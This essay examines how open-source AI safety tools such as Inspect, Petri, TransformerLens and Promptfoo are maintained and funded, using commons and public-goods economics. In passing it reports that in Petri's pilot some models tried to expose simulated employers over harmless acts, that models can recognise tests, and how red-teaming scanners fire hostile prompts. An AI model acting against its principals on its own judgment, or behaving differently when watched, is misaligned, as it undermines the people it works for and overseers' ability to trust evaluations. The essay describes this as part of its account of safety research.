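# Paying for open-source AI safety tools: commons, commercial capital and public funding

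## The tools, who keeps them running, and what makes them public goods

Open-source AI safety tools are free programs that people use to test AI models, examine their internal workings and probe them for dangerous or unwanted behaviour. "Open source" means that the licence allows anyone to read, use, change and share the code. Government institutes run these programs on new models, AI companies run them on their own products and sometimes on a competitor's, and academic researchers build experiments on top of them. Small teams maintain many of the tools, funded by a mixture of government contracts, charitable grants and company budgets. People disagree about whether this is a sound way to pay for the shared software (safety tooling, for short), as distinct from the research done with it.

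### What the tools do

An evaluation framework gives a model a set of tasks, records what the model does and scores the results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released a framework called Inspect in May 2024. Researchers can use Inspect to give a model software tools, run it on a long task inside a sealed-off computing environment (a sandbox) and have a second model grade the outcome. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had already run tens of thousands of samples through its own framework. After a three-month trial, it decided to replace that framework with Inspect, partly to avoid duplicating effort, according to its *Apollo is adopting Inspect*. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, built its cloud platform for evaluations on Inspect, which has more than 240 code contributors, according to AISI's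 *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*.

Inspect is a framework for running tests, and a companion collection, Inspect Evals, supplies ready-made ones. JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, wrote in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that each organisation had been writing its own version of the same benchmarks, so work was duplicated and nobody reviewed anybody else's. The collection was created to reduce this waste and now holds more than 120 evaluations, on subjects from mathematics to hacking. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation took its version of Cybench, a test of hacking skill, from Inspect Evals, according to an AISI employee's testimonial in a 2025 funding appeal by Arcadia Impact, the London organisation that then ran the collection. The lm-evaluation-harness, an older framework from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, runs standard academic benchmarks. Hugging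 Face, the main public host for AI models, used it to produce its Open LLM Leaderboard.

Auditing tools search for bad behaviour instead of working through a fixed list of questions. Petri, which the AI company Anthropic released in October 2025, uses three models. A researcher writes a short "seed" instruction describing a situation to test. An auditor model turns the seed into a scenario and holds a long conversation with the target model, inventing documents and tools and rewinding the conversation when an approach fails. A judge model then scores the transcript for deception, sycophancy and several dozen other traits. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a pilot on 14 models with 111 seeds. In the pilot, some models tried to expose their simulated employers for wrongdoing even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic cautions that the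 pilot is illustrative, not a definitive benchmark, and that the scores are more meaningful for comparing models than as absolute values.

Bloom, which appeared on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in December 2025, is narrower than Petri. It generates a suite of tests for one behaviour that the researcher names. A researcher could use it to measure how often a model flatters its users, then repeat the same measurement a month later. Researchers who do not yet know which behaviours to worry about would start with Petri.

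Interpretability libraries let researchers study a model's internal workings. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A library such as TransformerLens lets a researcher save, delete or replace them while the model runs. If replacing one component's activations changes the answer, that component probably helped produce it. Neel Nanda and co-authors used the library to work out how a small network had learned a task, in a study of "grokking", the sudden jump from memorising examples to solving new ones. Nanda had written TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic because he was "frustrated" with the free tools then available.

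A larger model will not fit on an ordinary researcher's machine. The nnsight library and the National Deep Inference Fabric, a computing service at Northeastern University that began with a grant from the US National Science Foundation, let researchers run experiments on a shared remote copy of the model instead. SAELens trains sparse autoencoders, which are small auxiliary networks that break activations into parts that people may find easier to interpret. Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can browse those parts. Google DeepMind used Neuronpedia to show the public Gemma Scope, its set of autoencoders for the Gemma models.

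Security scanners try known attacks on a model or a product built on one. NVIDIA's garak sends a chatbot a library of hostile prompts and reports which ones worked. Microsoft wrote PyRIT for its own red team, the staff who try to break the company's systems, and they used it to send thousands of malicious prompts to a Copilot assistant. Promptfoo does similar work for software developers, who can set it to run whenever they change their code. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, report 130,000 monthly users in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*. Compared with Inspect or TransformerLens, it is a mass-market product, and a large share of its users are companies buying protection for their own products.

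### Who keeps them running

A maintainer is a person with the authority and duty to accept changes to a project and release new versions. The steward is the organisation that holds the project's name, code repository and release process. Stewardship and funding are clear for garak and PyRIT, because a large company wrote each tool and pays its own staff to maintain it. Six other tools have changed steward or have funding that is hard to identify. Their position in late 2026 was as follows.

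| Tool | Steward | Licence | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute, with a growing role for Meridian Labs | MIT | UK government, through the institute |
| Inspect Evals | Generality Labs | MIT | AISI contracts in 2025; the package page names no current funder |
| Petri | Meridian Labs | Open source | Anthropic until May 2026; the documentation names no current funder |
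| Bloom | Anthropic; Meridian Labs documents a version that runs on Petri | Open source | Anthropic |
| TransformerLens | The project itself, under Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson | MIT | The documentation names no funder |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | MIT | OpenAI; before that, a commercial product built on the free one |

Inspect Evals also uses the MIT licence, according to Good First Issue's *UKGovernmentBEIS/inspect_evals*. This licence lets anyone copy, alter and even sell the code if they keep the copyright notice, so readers can't learn much from the licences about who is in charge.

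Inspect is an unclear case, because the person who knows it best, Allaire, now works for a different organisation from the one named as its author. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), the package page for a September release, lists the institute as author. Allaire has since founded Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software, and Anthropic lists Inspect among Meridian's tools in its announcement that Petri was moving there too. Inspect also still appears under his account on PyPI, the public index for Python software, which normally means he can publish new versions.

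Inspect Evals began as a joint effort of AISI, Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) credited AISI with funding development and maintenance, and the foundation Open Philanthropy with funding the coordination of volunteers. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) now lists Generality Labs, another London nonprofit, as the maintainer. Some of the work on Inspect has had even less secure funding. One developer supported himself through Manifund, a website for charitable grants, by asking donors for one more month at a time. Meridian Labs based two of its own packages on his code.

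### Public good and commons

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves no less for others and when it is impractical to exclude people who do not pay. Released open-source code meets both conditions, because copying a tool such as Inspect does not affect anyone else's copy and the licence allows anyone to use it.

A tool's owner chooses whether it has that second property, so software of the same kind can be a public good or a private asset. The design of TransformerLens draws heavily on Garcon, a tool that Anthropic built for its own researchers. Any number of outsiders could have used Garcon at no loss to Anthropic's staff, but they did not have access to it, so Nanda wrote a free equivalent.

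A commons is a resource that its users and producers govern together under shared rules, without leaving the decisions to an owner or the state. The term describes who decides about a tool, whereas "public good" describes the kind of thing the tool is. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but a resource can be either one without being the other. A fishing ground that local fishers manage together is a commons but not a public good, because every fish one of them lands leaves fewer for the rest. Promptfoo is a public good because it remains free under the MIT licence, but it is not a commons because a single company now owns it.

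Inspect Evals falls somewhere in between. For its first two years, outsiders could submit code directly to the collection. The project now accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance and asks everyone else to report faults and upload their test logs. Anyone can still download every evaluation, so the collection is as much a public good as before. But it is a weaker commons, at least for the shared core, because fewer people can change it. Outsiders can still publish a new test in their own repository and have the project list it.

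The distinction matters for funding because users of a public good can leave others to pay for it, which economists call free riding. Whether they do, and whether shared rules can stop them, depends on how the tool is governed as well as what kind of good it is.

### Writing, maintaining and running

Three different bills arrive for a piece of safety tooling, and arguments about funding go wrong when they mix them up.

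The cost of writing a tool can be substantial (Apollo said that Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves"), but it does not rise with the number of users. Volunteers will do much of the writing because it produces papers and builds reputations. There may even be too much of it. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), which records a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists, lists duplicated tools that do not work together among the difficulties that developers face.

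Somebody then has to maintain the tool, which means reviewing contributions, fixing bugs and keeping it compatible with new models and the other software it relies on. Maintenance does not fit the description of a public good. Code can be copied without limit, but an hour that a maintainer spends on one user's bug is not available to the next user. Popularity makes this worse, because more users file more reports. Arcadia Impact promised a first response to proposed changes within three days and sometimes had to deal with urgent requests from prominent users within 24 hours. It found that the work grew as users and contributors multiplied.

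Code contributed by volunteers also takes work to check and maintain. Abbas and colleagues organised volunteers into five-week cohorts, with one technical manager to every five to ten engineers. Each volunteer wrote a plan, which the manager and a peer reviewed before programming started, and the finished code was reviewed again. Maintainers then ran leading models on part of each test to check that the scores came within 5 per cent of the published ones. The scores often fell outside that range, usually because the original researchers had not fully reported how they configured the model. By May 2026, according to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*, the project had concluded that keeping everything up to standard in one package "was not sustainable". New tests now stay in their authors' own repositories, and the project keeps a list of them. This shifts the upkeep from the central team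 to many separate authors, some of whom will presumably move on to other things.

A finished tool still needs maintenance because the software it depends on keeps changing. A typical program uses dozens of other packages, called dependencies, each with its own maintainers and release schedule. When a Hugging Face package moved to version 4.0.0, some of the tests in Inspect Evals stopped working. Arcadia Impact also warned of a worse case, in which a test still runs but behaves differently, and users get wrong scores without anyone noticing. Maintainers can freeze every dependency at an old version, but two tests may need different versions of the same package, in which case they cannot be installed together.

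Models change too, and this affects interpretability libraries most. To save or replace an activation, a library has to locate it within the model, and each model family is structured differently. TransformerLens covers more than 50 families. Supporting Mamba, which lacks the attention mechanism used in most language models, required separate adapters and 81 additional tests because the library's usual test suite is built for transformers. Adapting that suite would require a rewrite, which the maintainers have put off until there is demand. Improvements to a library can also create work for its users. Version 3 of TransformerLens introduced an interface that handles model weights differently by default, so researchers with older code must either convert it or turn on a compatibility mode to get matching numbers.

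Unlike ordinary software, auditing tools can also become less effective while their code still runs. Petri's auditor could originally write the opening words of the target's reply, a technique called prefilling. Many leading models no longer permit this, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* now disables it by default. Models can also recognise that they are being tested, which makes their behaviour a poor guide to what they do elsewhere. Petri's third version added a component that uses the instructions and surrounding software of a real product to make the test harder to spot.

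The final cost is running the tool, chiefly computing power and fees to the companies that host models. A full default audit with Petri now uses more than 170 seeds, each with up to 30 turns of conversation, and a leading model as judge. It takes a few hours and what Meridian Labs calls "a non-trivial API spend". Anthropic's pilot was even more demanding because it used five different models as auditor and as judge. It produced 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores for each model tested, or nearly 39,000 sets of scores across all 14 models. When people install a program themselves, whoever runs the test pays. With a hosted service such as the National Deep Inference Fabric or Neuronpedia, the host pays, and each additional user adds to its bill. Computer time, unlike code, is also scarce, so a hosted service is not a pure public good even when it is free to use.

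Maintaining tests includes paying for computing, because maintainers must run the tests to check them. Contributors to Inspect Evals often ran only a random sample of the questions, capped at $100 or at 10 to 20 per cent of the total. Abbas and colleagues concede that this adds noise and may miss rare but important cases. A shortage of money for computing can therefore leave flaws in the tool.

### Three positions

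Advocates of the commons hold that the people who use and build these tools can maintain them by sharing the work under common rules, with modest outside support. Others argue that investors seeking a return will underfund the tools because they cannot charge for benefits that go to everyone, so donors or governments must make up the difference. A third group expects AI companies to pay out of self-interest, since they need the tools themselves and gain when testing is cheap and credible.

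All three can accept that new tools will get written. They disagree about maintenance and how much of the running cost anyone should share, partly because they disagree about whether the shortfall is large enough to damage the tools or amounts to a few salaries that existing donors could cover. They also disagree about whether outsiders can still rely on a tool after an AI company has bought it or given it away, and whether charitable money is a real alternative to company money, given that some of the largest donors' fortunes may depend on the value of the AI companies whose models the tools are meant to test.

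## The case that a commons can sustain the tools

Supporters of the commons argue that a project can divide some kinds of work into pieces so small and so easy to check that volunteers will do them out of ordinary motives such as curiosity and ambition. Their main precedent is free software, which succeeded on a large scale before anyone had a good theory of why it existed.

### Benkler's three conditions

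Yochai Benkler's *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm* (2002) offered a theory of how free software is produced, starting from the economist Ronald Coase's account of why firms exist. In a market, people use prices to decide what is worth doing, but making and enforcing contracts has a cost, and when that cost is high enough, it is cheaper to put people under a manager. Free software fitted neither arrangement. Some contributors were paid by employers, but mostly neither prices nor managers determined who worked on what. Benkler called this third arrangement, in which many contributors choose their own tasks and share the result, commons-based peer production.

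Benkler thought a commons had an advantage over firms and markets in matching people to work. A manager has to guess who would be good at a task and who would enjoy it, whereas a programmer reading a list of faults usually knows which ones she could fix, and she can try without needing a contract. This suits safety tooling, where the person who best understands how to score a particular benchmark may be a doctoral student whom no steward would have known to hire. People also misjudge their own abilities, so Benkler adds that practically every successful project has some way to weed out bad contributions.

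Benkler argues that the success of peer production depends on three conditions rather than on a project's total size or cost. The work has to be modular, meaning that people can produce the parts independently and at different times. Most of the modules have to be small, because people willing to give a project an hour will not give it a month. Integration, which means checking the contributions and fitting them together, has to take little effort. NASA's Clickworkers project met all three conditions. Tens of thousands of people marked craters on images of Mars in five-minute sessions, and software combined their marks and averaged out the mistakes. Benkler thought novels would probably be hard to write this way.

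Safety tools are harder to divide among contributors than the Mars project but easier than a novel. The tests in Inspect Evals are modules, since one person can write a chemistry test without knowing anything about the hacking tests. These modules are not especially small, judging by the five-week volunteer cohorts that Abbas and colleagues organised. The core of a framework such as Inspect is harder to divide, because a change to how it records results can affect every test that runs on it.

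Free riding worries Benkler less than it worries most economists. Someone who downloads a program and gives nothing back doesn't stop its developers from making full use of it. A project needs enough contributors to succeed, but they can be a tiny share of its users. If one person abandons a module, another can pick it up. Contributors who hope for reputation or consulting work may even gain from free riders, because a popular program is a better advertisement. Benkler's argument holds only if free riders merely fail to contribute and do not actively undermine production.

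He did not claim that peer production would replace firms or that it was always more efficient. He left the question of when it works better than money and management to later research.

### Ostrom's rules for a lasting commons

Benkler explained how a project attracts work. Elinor Ostrom, a Nobel laureate in economics, had studied how groups maintain a shared resource over generations. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that herders sharing a pasture would ruin it, because each gets the full benefit of an extra animal but bears only part of the damage. Ostrom replied that Hardin had described a pasture with no rules. She documented fisheries, forests and irrigation systems whose users had made their own rules and kept them going, in some cases for centuries, without selling the resource or handing it to the state.

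She drew eight design principles from these cases, and *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Eduardo Garrido-Merchán, 2026) restates them for AI. A lasting commons has clear boundaries, so that people know what the resource is and who may use it. Members take amounts that suit local conditions and bear some relation to what they contribute. Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them. The monitors are members or answer to members, penalties start small and rise with the offence, and members can resolve disputes quickly and cheaply. Outside authorities accept the group's right to organise. Where the resource belongs to a larger system, smaller groups sit inside larger ones, each with its own responsibilities.

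These principles may apply to software even though code, unlike fish, does not run out. As Garrido-Merchán reports a 2007 argument by Charlotte Hess and Ostrom, information itself may be inexhaustible, but the labour and infrastructure that keep it usable are not. He applies this to evaluation software: libraries decay without maintenance, and an old benchmark loses its value as developers train models on its questions.

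The two traditions disagree about whether anything stays scarce after information is released. Benkler held that the only problem is getting information produced, because once it exists there is nothing to ration. Hess and Ostrom think some scarcity remains. They seem to be right about safety tools, because maintainers' time is scarce even though code is not. On Benkler's view a project needs enough contributors, while on Hess and Ostrom's it also needs rules about who gets the maintainers' time.

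An open-source project can use only some of those rules. Fishers can ban a persistent cheat from fishing, but the steward of a tool under the MIT licence cannot stop anyone from using it, however little they give back. The steward can still decide whose code to review and whose requests to answer first. Inspect Evals set this kind of boundary when it restricted direct contributions. Its register of outside tests resembles Ostrom's nested groups.

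Garrido-Merchán concedes that benchmarks and shared libraries fit two of the principles poorly. Their communities have few ways to penalise free riding other than social exclusion, and the best-resourced organisations capture a disproportionate share of the benefit. His paper is a classification built from published literature, so it can show that safety tools resemble other commons in some respects, but not that following the principles makes a tool last. For that he relies on a large study of open-source projects by Charles Schweik and Robert English, which found that the projects that lasted had clear governance, low barriers to contribution and active maintenance. The finding about active maintenance is less helpful, because the dispute is over how to secure it.

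### Why people contribute without a price

The most dependable motive for contributing is probably a contributor's own need for the tool. Nanda wrote TransformerLens because he needed it, and a researcher whose experiment fails because of a bug has good reason to fix it. Sending the fix to the project takes little extra work and saves her from reapplying it to each new version.

Reputation and careers matter too, since public code lets a future employer or supervisor see what someone can do. Benkler doubted that this explained as much as people said. Two of the most successful free software projects of the time, Apache and the Free Software Foundation, did not publish the names of individual contributors. Others contribute to learn a skill, or because they enjoy the work or believe in the cause.

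Paying people for a task can make them less willing to do it. Benkler writes the reward for a task, apart from the pleasure of doing it, as R = Ms + SPp, where M is the payment, s adjusts it for how much extra money matters to the person, SP is the social and psychological reward, and p is the effect of payment on that reward. When p is negative, payment can reduce the total reward. A wealthy person may happily volunteer to serve lunch at a soup kitchen but would be unlikely to do it for wages. Paying other people can have a similar effect. Volunteer moderators at the internet company AOL left when they realised they were adding to the company's value. But some people made billions from free software while leaders of major projects earned nothing, and contributors kept contributing. Benkler considered it an open empirical question how strong the effect is. The free software record suggests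 that a commons can put a few people on salary without driving everyone else away.

*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 developers of open language models, from 14 projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. The projects included volunteer communities, research institutes, startups and large technology companies. Developers wanted to widen access to AI, promote open science, build up a regional industry or get their own languages represented. Governance ranged from central control by a company to decentralised volunteer groups, and most projects had fairly formal structures. Few outsiders took part in the early stages of building a model, but many more joined after its release.

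These findings give the commons case some support. The interviews covered software and evaluation as well as models, and Linåker and colleagues found that modularity and the expertise required helped determine who could contribute, much as Benkler would have predicted. They cite EleutherAI, which wrote the lm-evaluation-harness, as one of the pioneering grassroots groups. The support is limited, though, because the study had 17 interviewees across 14 projects, so most projects were described by only one person. The sample also consisted of developers who could speak for a project, which left out people who had stopped contributing.

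The larger problem may be that contributors drift away. Linåker and colleagues cite earlier research on Hugging Face, where developers gather round a model when it comes out and soon move to a newer one. Tools may keep their users longer than models do. Still, most of the motives above encourage people to start projects or add to them more than to maintain them. A new benchmark can become a paper and a line on a CV, but a routine compatibility fix is less likely to. Contributors who need a tool themselves have a reason to maintain it, but only while they are using it.

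### TransformerLens 3.0 as a test

TransformerLens is a useful test of Benkler's conditions because its maintainers redesigned it partly to make contributions easier. Versions 1 and 2 contained their own general-purpose transformer, the type of network behind most language models. To support a new kind of model, someone had to reproduce it within that shared implementation. Researchers could then use the same analysis code on every supported model. But each new architecture took a lot of programming, and any difference from the original model could introduce bugs. Jonah Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls this the biggest "pain point" of the earlier versions. Support for new models fell behind, and requests for particular models accumulated.

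Version 3, released in April 2026, loads a model's original implementation from Hugging Face's Transformers library and wraps it without changing it. Each architecture has one adapter, a piece of code that identifies the attention layers, the embedding and other parts of any model with that architecture. Version 3 then attaches hook points, where a researcher can read or change activations, in the same way across models. At release it supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, compared with roughly two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out.

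The new design meets Benkler's conditions better than the old one did. Each adapter is a separate module, so its author doesn't need to change anyone else's, and writing one is a smaller job than reimplementing a model. Integration also takes less work, because every new adapter must go through an automated suite that compares the wrapped model's outputs with the original's. The original outputs provide a definite standard, which many code reviews lack. A person presumably still has to read the adapter, since it could label one of the model's internal parts wrongly even when the outputs are right.

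Volunteers cannot easily share out much of the work that remains. The redesign took more than a year. Larson thanks many contributors but gives Bryce Meyer much of the credit for the design. Larson finished the release himself after taking over as primary maintainer. He then had to clear a backlog of proposed changes and fix bugs as people moved their projects to the new version. An extra layer of code keeps the old hook names working, but he notes that it takes real work to maintain. Nobody had settled how the new version should spread a large model over several processors. The instructions for writing adapters also needed work before newcomers could follow them without knowing the library deeply. In his announcement, Larson invites anyone with a critical bug to book time in his calendar.

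The wrapper also means that TransformerLens no longer has to maintain its own copy of each model, but it relies more heavily on the people who maintain Hugging Face's version. That is a sensible trade for a small project, though part of this commons now depends on a company's library.

So the redesign bears out Benkler's theory for one part of the library. Outsiders can add support for new models in manageable pieces because two people first did a large job that couldn't be divided, and one of them is still needed to maintain the result.

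### Many users, one or two maintainers

Nadia Eghbal, who writes about the people who maintain open-source software, objects that many projects normally have thousands of users and only one or two maintainers. If she is right, Linux is a misleading model for other projects, because when a typical project's overworked maintainer leaves, its users do not form a team to take over.

Defenders of the commons can reply that Benkler never required everyone to share in the integration. Linux itself has a hierarchy of reviewers. He argued that a few volunteers could integrate contributions for little return if tools and automation reduced the effort, or that a public body or a firm could pay for the work, provided that nobody took ownership of the common product. NASA, for example, supported the Clickworkers. On this reading, having one or two maintainers for thousands of users is a sign of efficiency.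 The project gets everything else free, and an outside funder need only cover the work that volunteers won't do.

They can also point out that the ratio depends partly on design. TransformerLens reduced the work per model, and Inspect Evals moved tests out to their authors. Both changes help a small core support a larger body of work. If a maintainer leaves, the licence allows anyone to continue from a copy of the code (a fork), so users do not lose what already exists.

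These replies answer the charge that concentration is fatal, but they also somewhat weaken the case for a commons. A commons that needs a paid person at its centre depends on whoever pays the salary, and a licence to continue the code is of little use without somebody who understands it. Benkler's argument also assumed large projects. He said the problem of incentives becomes trivial when a project can draw on enough contributions, and he had in mind projects with tens of thousands of participants. Inspect has hundreds of contributors, which is a lot for a safety tool. Probably far fewer people can review changes to an interpretability library, and many of them have their own research to do.

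### What coding agents change

AI coding agents, which write and alter software from short instructions, could relieve this shortage of people. Larson is building a tool that uses Claude, Anthropic's model, to draft the foundation of a TransformerLens adapter from the name of a Hugging Face architecture. A contributor would then correct and complete the draft. In the longer term, he may aim to automate adapter creation entirely. In Benkler's terms, an agent makes the modules smaller, measured in human effort. This approach suits adapters because the verification suite can reject a draft with wrong outputs before anyone reads it.

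Agents may also weaken the reasons for maintaining a project. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when programmers "vibe code", letting an agent choose and assemble open-source packages for a user who may never learn which ones it picked. Such a user reads no documentation, reports no bugs and has no reason to hire the maintainer. The paper cites Tailwind, a free toolkit for designing web pages. Its downloads have kept growing, but its creator reported that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40 per cent since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80 per cent.

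Their economic model compares this loss with the savings from cheaper programming. Developers pay to build a package, find out how good it is, and release it if the expected rewards cover the fixed cost of sharing it, which includes maintenance. The rewards include money, reputation and job prospects, and they depend on how many people use the package directly. While only developers use agents, software gets cheaper to build and its quality rises. Once users switch to agents too, the rewards shrink in proportion to the share who have switched. Suppose that share reaches 70 per cent. With the values that Koren and colleagues take from earlier research, development costs fall by about 12 per cent. That saving would let the reward per user fall by about 11 per cent without reducing the number of developers who enter, but the reward falls by 70 per cent.

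The paper's title overstates the result, which depends on the assumption that all rewards come from direct users. Relaxing that assumption changes the outcome. At the same 70 per cent, developers keep entering at the old rate if at least 84 per cent of their rewards come from sources that do not depend on how people use the software, such as foundation grants. Several safety tools may already be in that position, because a government or a donor pays for them and they sell nothing. Promptfoo was more exposed when it depended on sales. Outside funding protects the tools in the commons but makes them depend on funders, and it doesn't replace the lost bug reports or the users who would have become contributors.

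Koren and colleagues' model also assumes that agents reduce the cost of building software but not the cost of sharing it. The number of shared packages in the model is proportional to the reward per user divided by the fixed cost of sharing, so if agents cut that cost by 70 per cent as well, the number would not fall at all. How many packages are shared therefore depends heavily on whether agents make maintenance cheaper or more expensive, and Larson's generator is an attempt to make it cheaper.

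Evidence from projects that receive code written by other people's agents suggests the opposite effect. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular and mature open-source projects and found 1,786 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that maintainers had marked as low-quality machine output. Of these, 13 dated from September 2025 and 335 from July 2026. Maintainers merged few of them and typically closed them within three days. Contributors disclosed AI use in only 14 per cent of cases. Koren and colleagues report that the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, put the share of machine-written junk among its security reports at 20 per cent in 2025, and that volunteers spent hours checking vulnerabilities that did not exist.

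The flagged requests appeared in only 76 of the 10,000 projects, and half of those projects had fewer than five. So the problem is not yet widespread, although the search would have missed any project whose maintainers close bad requests without labelling them. The burden fell mainly on a few popular projects. Hugging Face's Transformers library had 454 of the flagged requests, about a quarter of the total and more than any other. TransformerLens 3.0 wraps this library, so some of the maintenance once done in TransformerLens now falls to a project with a heavy review burden of its own.

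Benkler's proviso about free riders fails here, because a person who submits a bad machine-written change adds to the work of the maintainer who has to read it. Ostrom's graduated penalties don't work well either, since they depend on offenders coming back. Raskin and colleagues counted 1,074 authors behind the flagged requests, and the median author had opened just one, so warning or banning them afterwards would achieve little.

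The remaining issue is boundaries on who and what a project accepts. The code-hosting site Codeberg has banned contributions generated by language models, and GitHub, the largest such site, has announced features that let projects limit contributions from outsiders. These limits protect maintainers' time, but they also affect newcomers who have done nothing wrong. Raskin and colleagues describe an analysis of 294 projects in which pull requests rose during 2025 while the share that maintainers accepted fell, with a larger drop for one-time contributors than for others. Some of those people would have contributed again, and projects with one or two maintainers need newcomers who could eventually replace them.

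## The case that capital underfunds them

A project with one overworked maintainer may find nobody to pay for a second, even when she would be worth more to the tool's users than her salary. People who think that capital underfunds safety tools explain this mostly with the economics of public goods, which predates AI and which economists largely accept. Their arguments about safety tools in particular are newer and easier to dispute.

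### Samuelson's condition

A company buying a laptop compares the price with what the laptop is worth to the company. But a fix to a shared program goes to every user, so its total value is the sum of its value to each of them. The fix may therefore be well worth making even if no single user would pay for it.

The economist Paul Samuelson published the general rule in 1954. Society should keep adding to a public good until the marginal benefits of all its users, added together, equal the marginal cost ("marginal" refers to the effect of adding a little more). For a quantity G and n users, the condition is

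MB₁(G) + MB₂(G) + … + MBₙ(G) = MC(G).

A user who decides alone stops contributing when her own marginal benefit equals the marginal cost, which normally happens before the efficient level is reached. According to Bergstrom's lecture notes *Allocation and Distribution* (2002), Erik Lindahl and Howard Bowen both saw this before Samuelson. Bergstrom contrasts two ways of adding up demand. For laptops, economists add the quantities that people would buy at each price. For a public good, everyone uses the same units, so economists add the amounts that people would pay for a little more at each quantity.

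An invented example shows how much the two answers can differ. Suppose ten organisations use an evaluation framework, and each gains 60 ln(1+G) thousand dollars a year when G maintainers work on it, so each extra maintainer adds less than the one before. A maintainer costs 150 thousand dollars a year and does work that helps everyone, such as keeping the framework compatible with new models. In thousands of dollars, the maintainers are worth:

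| Maintainer | Worth to each organisation | Worth to all ten | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42 | 416 | 150 |
| Second | 24 | 243 | 150 |
| Third | 17 | 173 | 150 |
| Fourth | 13 | 134 | 150 |

No organisation would hire the first maintainer alone, because it would spend 150 to gain 42. Together, the ten organisations should hire three. Calculus gives the same result. One organisation's marginal benefit is 60/(1+G), which never exceeds 60 and so is always below the cost of 150. The total for all ten is 600/(1+G), which equals 150 when G is 3.

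If the ten split the bill equally, each would pay 45 thousand, gain 83 thousand and end up 38 thousand better off. But any one of them would do better by leaving the agreement. If one left and the other nine funded the amount best for the nine of them, which is 2.6 maintainers, the one that left would gain 77 thousand and pay nothing. That is about twice its net gain as a member.

The example assumes that what an organisation would pay for a better tool does not depend on how rich it is. Bergstrom considers this kind of assumption convenient but "not very realistic". Without it, the efficient quantity can depend on who has the money. In one of his examples, two people share a public good that one values more highly, and the efficient quantity rises with that person's share of the income. A university group with a small budget might offer little for a tool its work depends on, so adding up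 what users would pay gives more weight to the needs of rich users.

### One large user

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that self-interested people in a large group will not act in their common interest without coercion or a special reward. Ostrom, who studied groups that did cooperate, notes that his argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis". The name slightly overstates his claim, because he made an exception for small groups, where one member may gain enough from the good to pay for it alone.

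Suppose one of the ten organisations is a government institute that tests every major model and gains 300 ln(1+G), while the other nine still gain 60 ln(1+G). The first maintainer is now worth 208 thousand to the institute, so it hires one. A second would be worth 122 thousand, so it does not hire another. The other nine each gain 42 thousand and pay nothing.

But the institute's greater need also raises the amount the group should provide. The total marginal benefit is now 840/(1+G), which equals 150 when G is 4.6. With one maintainer, the ten organisations together gain 432 thousand after paying her salary, whereas with 4.6 they would gain 757 thousand. People use the tool and the institute is satisfied with its purchase, yet the group misses more than 40 per cent of its possible gain.

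Olson (2008), in *collective action*, describes the paradoxical "exploitation of the great by the small". In the example, the institute gets 36 per cent of the benefit and pays the entire cost. If the same total benefit were divided equally, so that each organisation gained 84 ln(1+G), none would hire anyone. A field with one dominant user may therefore have better tools than a field of equal users with the same total stake.

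Inspect looks rather like the second version of the example. The UK AI Security Institute needs a framework for its own testing, and Apollo Research and METR benefit from what it pays for. As a government body, the institute may also count benefits to outsiders when it sets a budget, which Olson's self-interested member would not. But if it counts only its own needs, it will stop hiring maintainers when another one is no longer worth the salary to the institute, no matter how many other people use Inspect.

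Olson's other remedy was the selective incentive, a benefit that only contributors receive. For an open-source tool, maintainers could answer paying members' bug reports first. That might raise some money, but users who rarely need help would still have no reason to pay.

### Why investors hold back

An investor who doesn't use the tool could still pay for the maintainers and charge the users. Free riding need not be a problem if the seller keeps the program closed and can exclude those who don't pay. In the version with ten equal organisations, the seller might charge each one 60 thousand, collect 600 thousand, spend 450 thousand on three maintainers and keep the remaining 150 thousand. Each customer would still be 23 thousand better off.

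In papers published in 1959 and 1962, the economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow explained why markets work badly for knowledge. Arrow expected private firms to invest too little in research because the results are uncertain, a firm captures only part of their value, and the same discovery can serve any number of users. A buyer cannot tell what information is worth until she has it, and then she no longer needs to buy it. Even a patent gives only partial protection, since using an idea tends to reveal it. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) describes the result as a spillover, in which rival firms use a discovery without paying for it. This raises society's return on the research but not the investor's.

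Even when a seller can exclude people who don't pay, the price keeps out some who would benefit. Suppose the framework would be worth 5 thousand dollars to a doctoral student but is priced at 60 thousand. She goes without it, although her copy would cost nobody anything. To offer her a discount, the seller would have to learn what each customer can afford and prevent resale. In Arrow's argument, charging for knowledge reduces its use, but giving it away removes the reward for producing it.

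Arrow thought the shortfall would be worst for basic research, whose results are mainly useful to other researchers. Interpretability libraries seem close to that case. TransformerLens users produce papers, some of which may eventually help somebody build a safer product, but no seller could trace that benefit and charge the product's builder for it. Promptfoo was at the other extreme, because its customers were buying protection for their own products and knew what a failure would cost them. So investors probably neglect some kinds of safety tooling much more than others.

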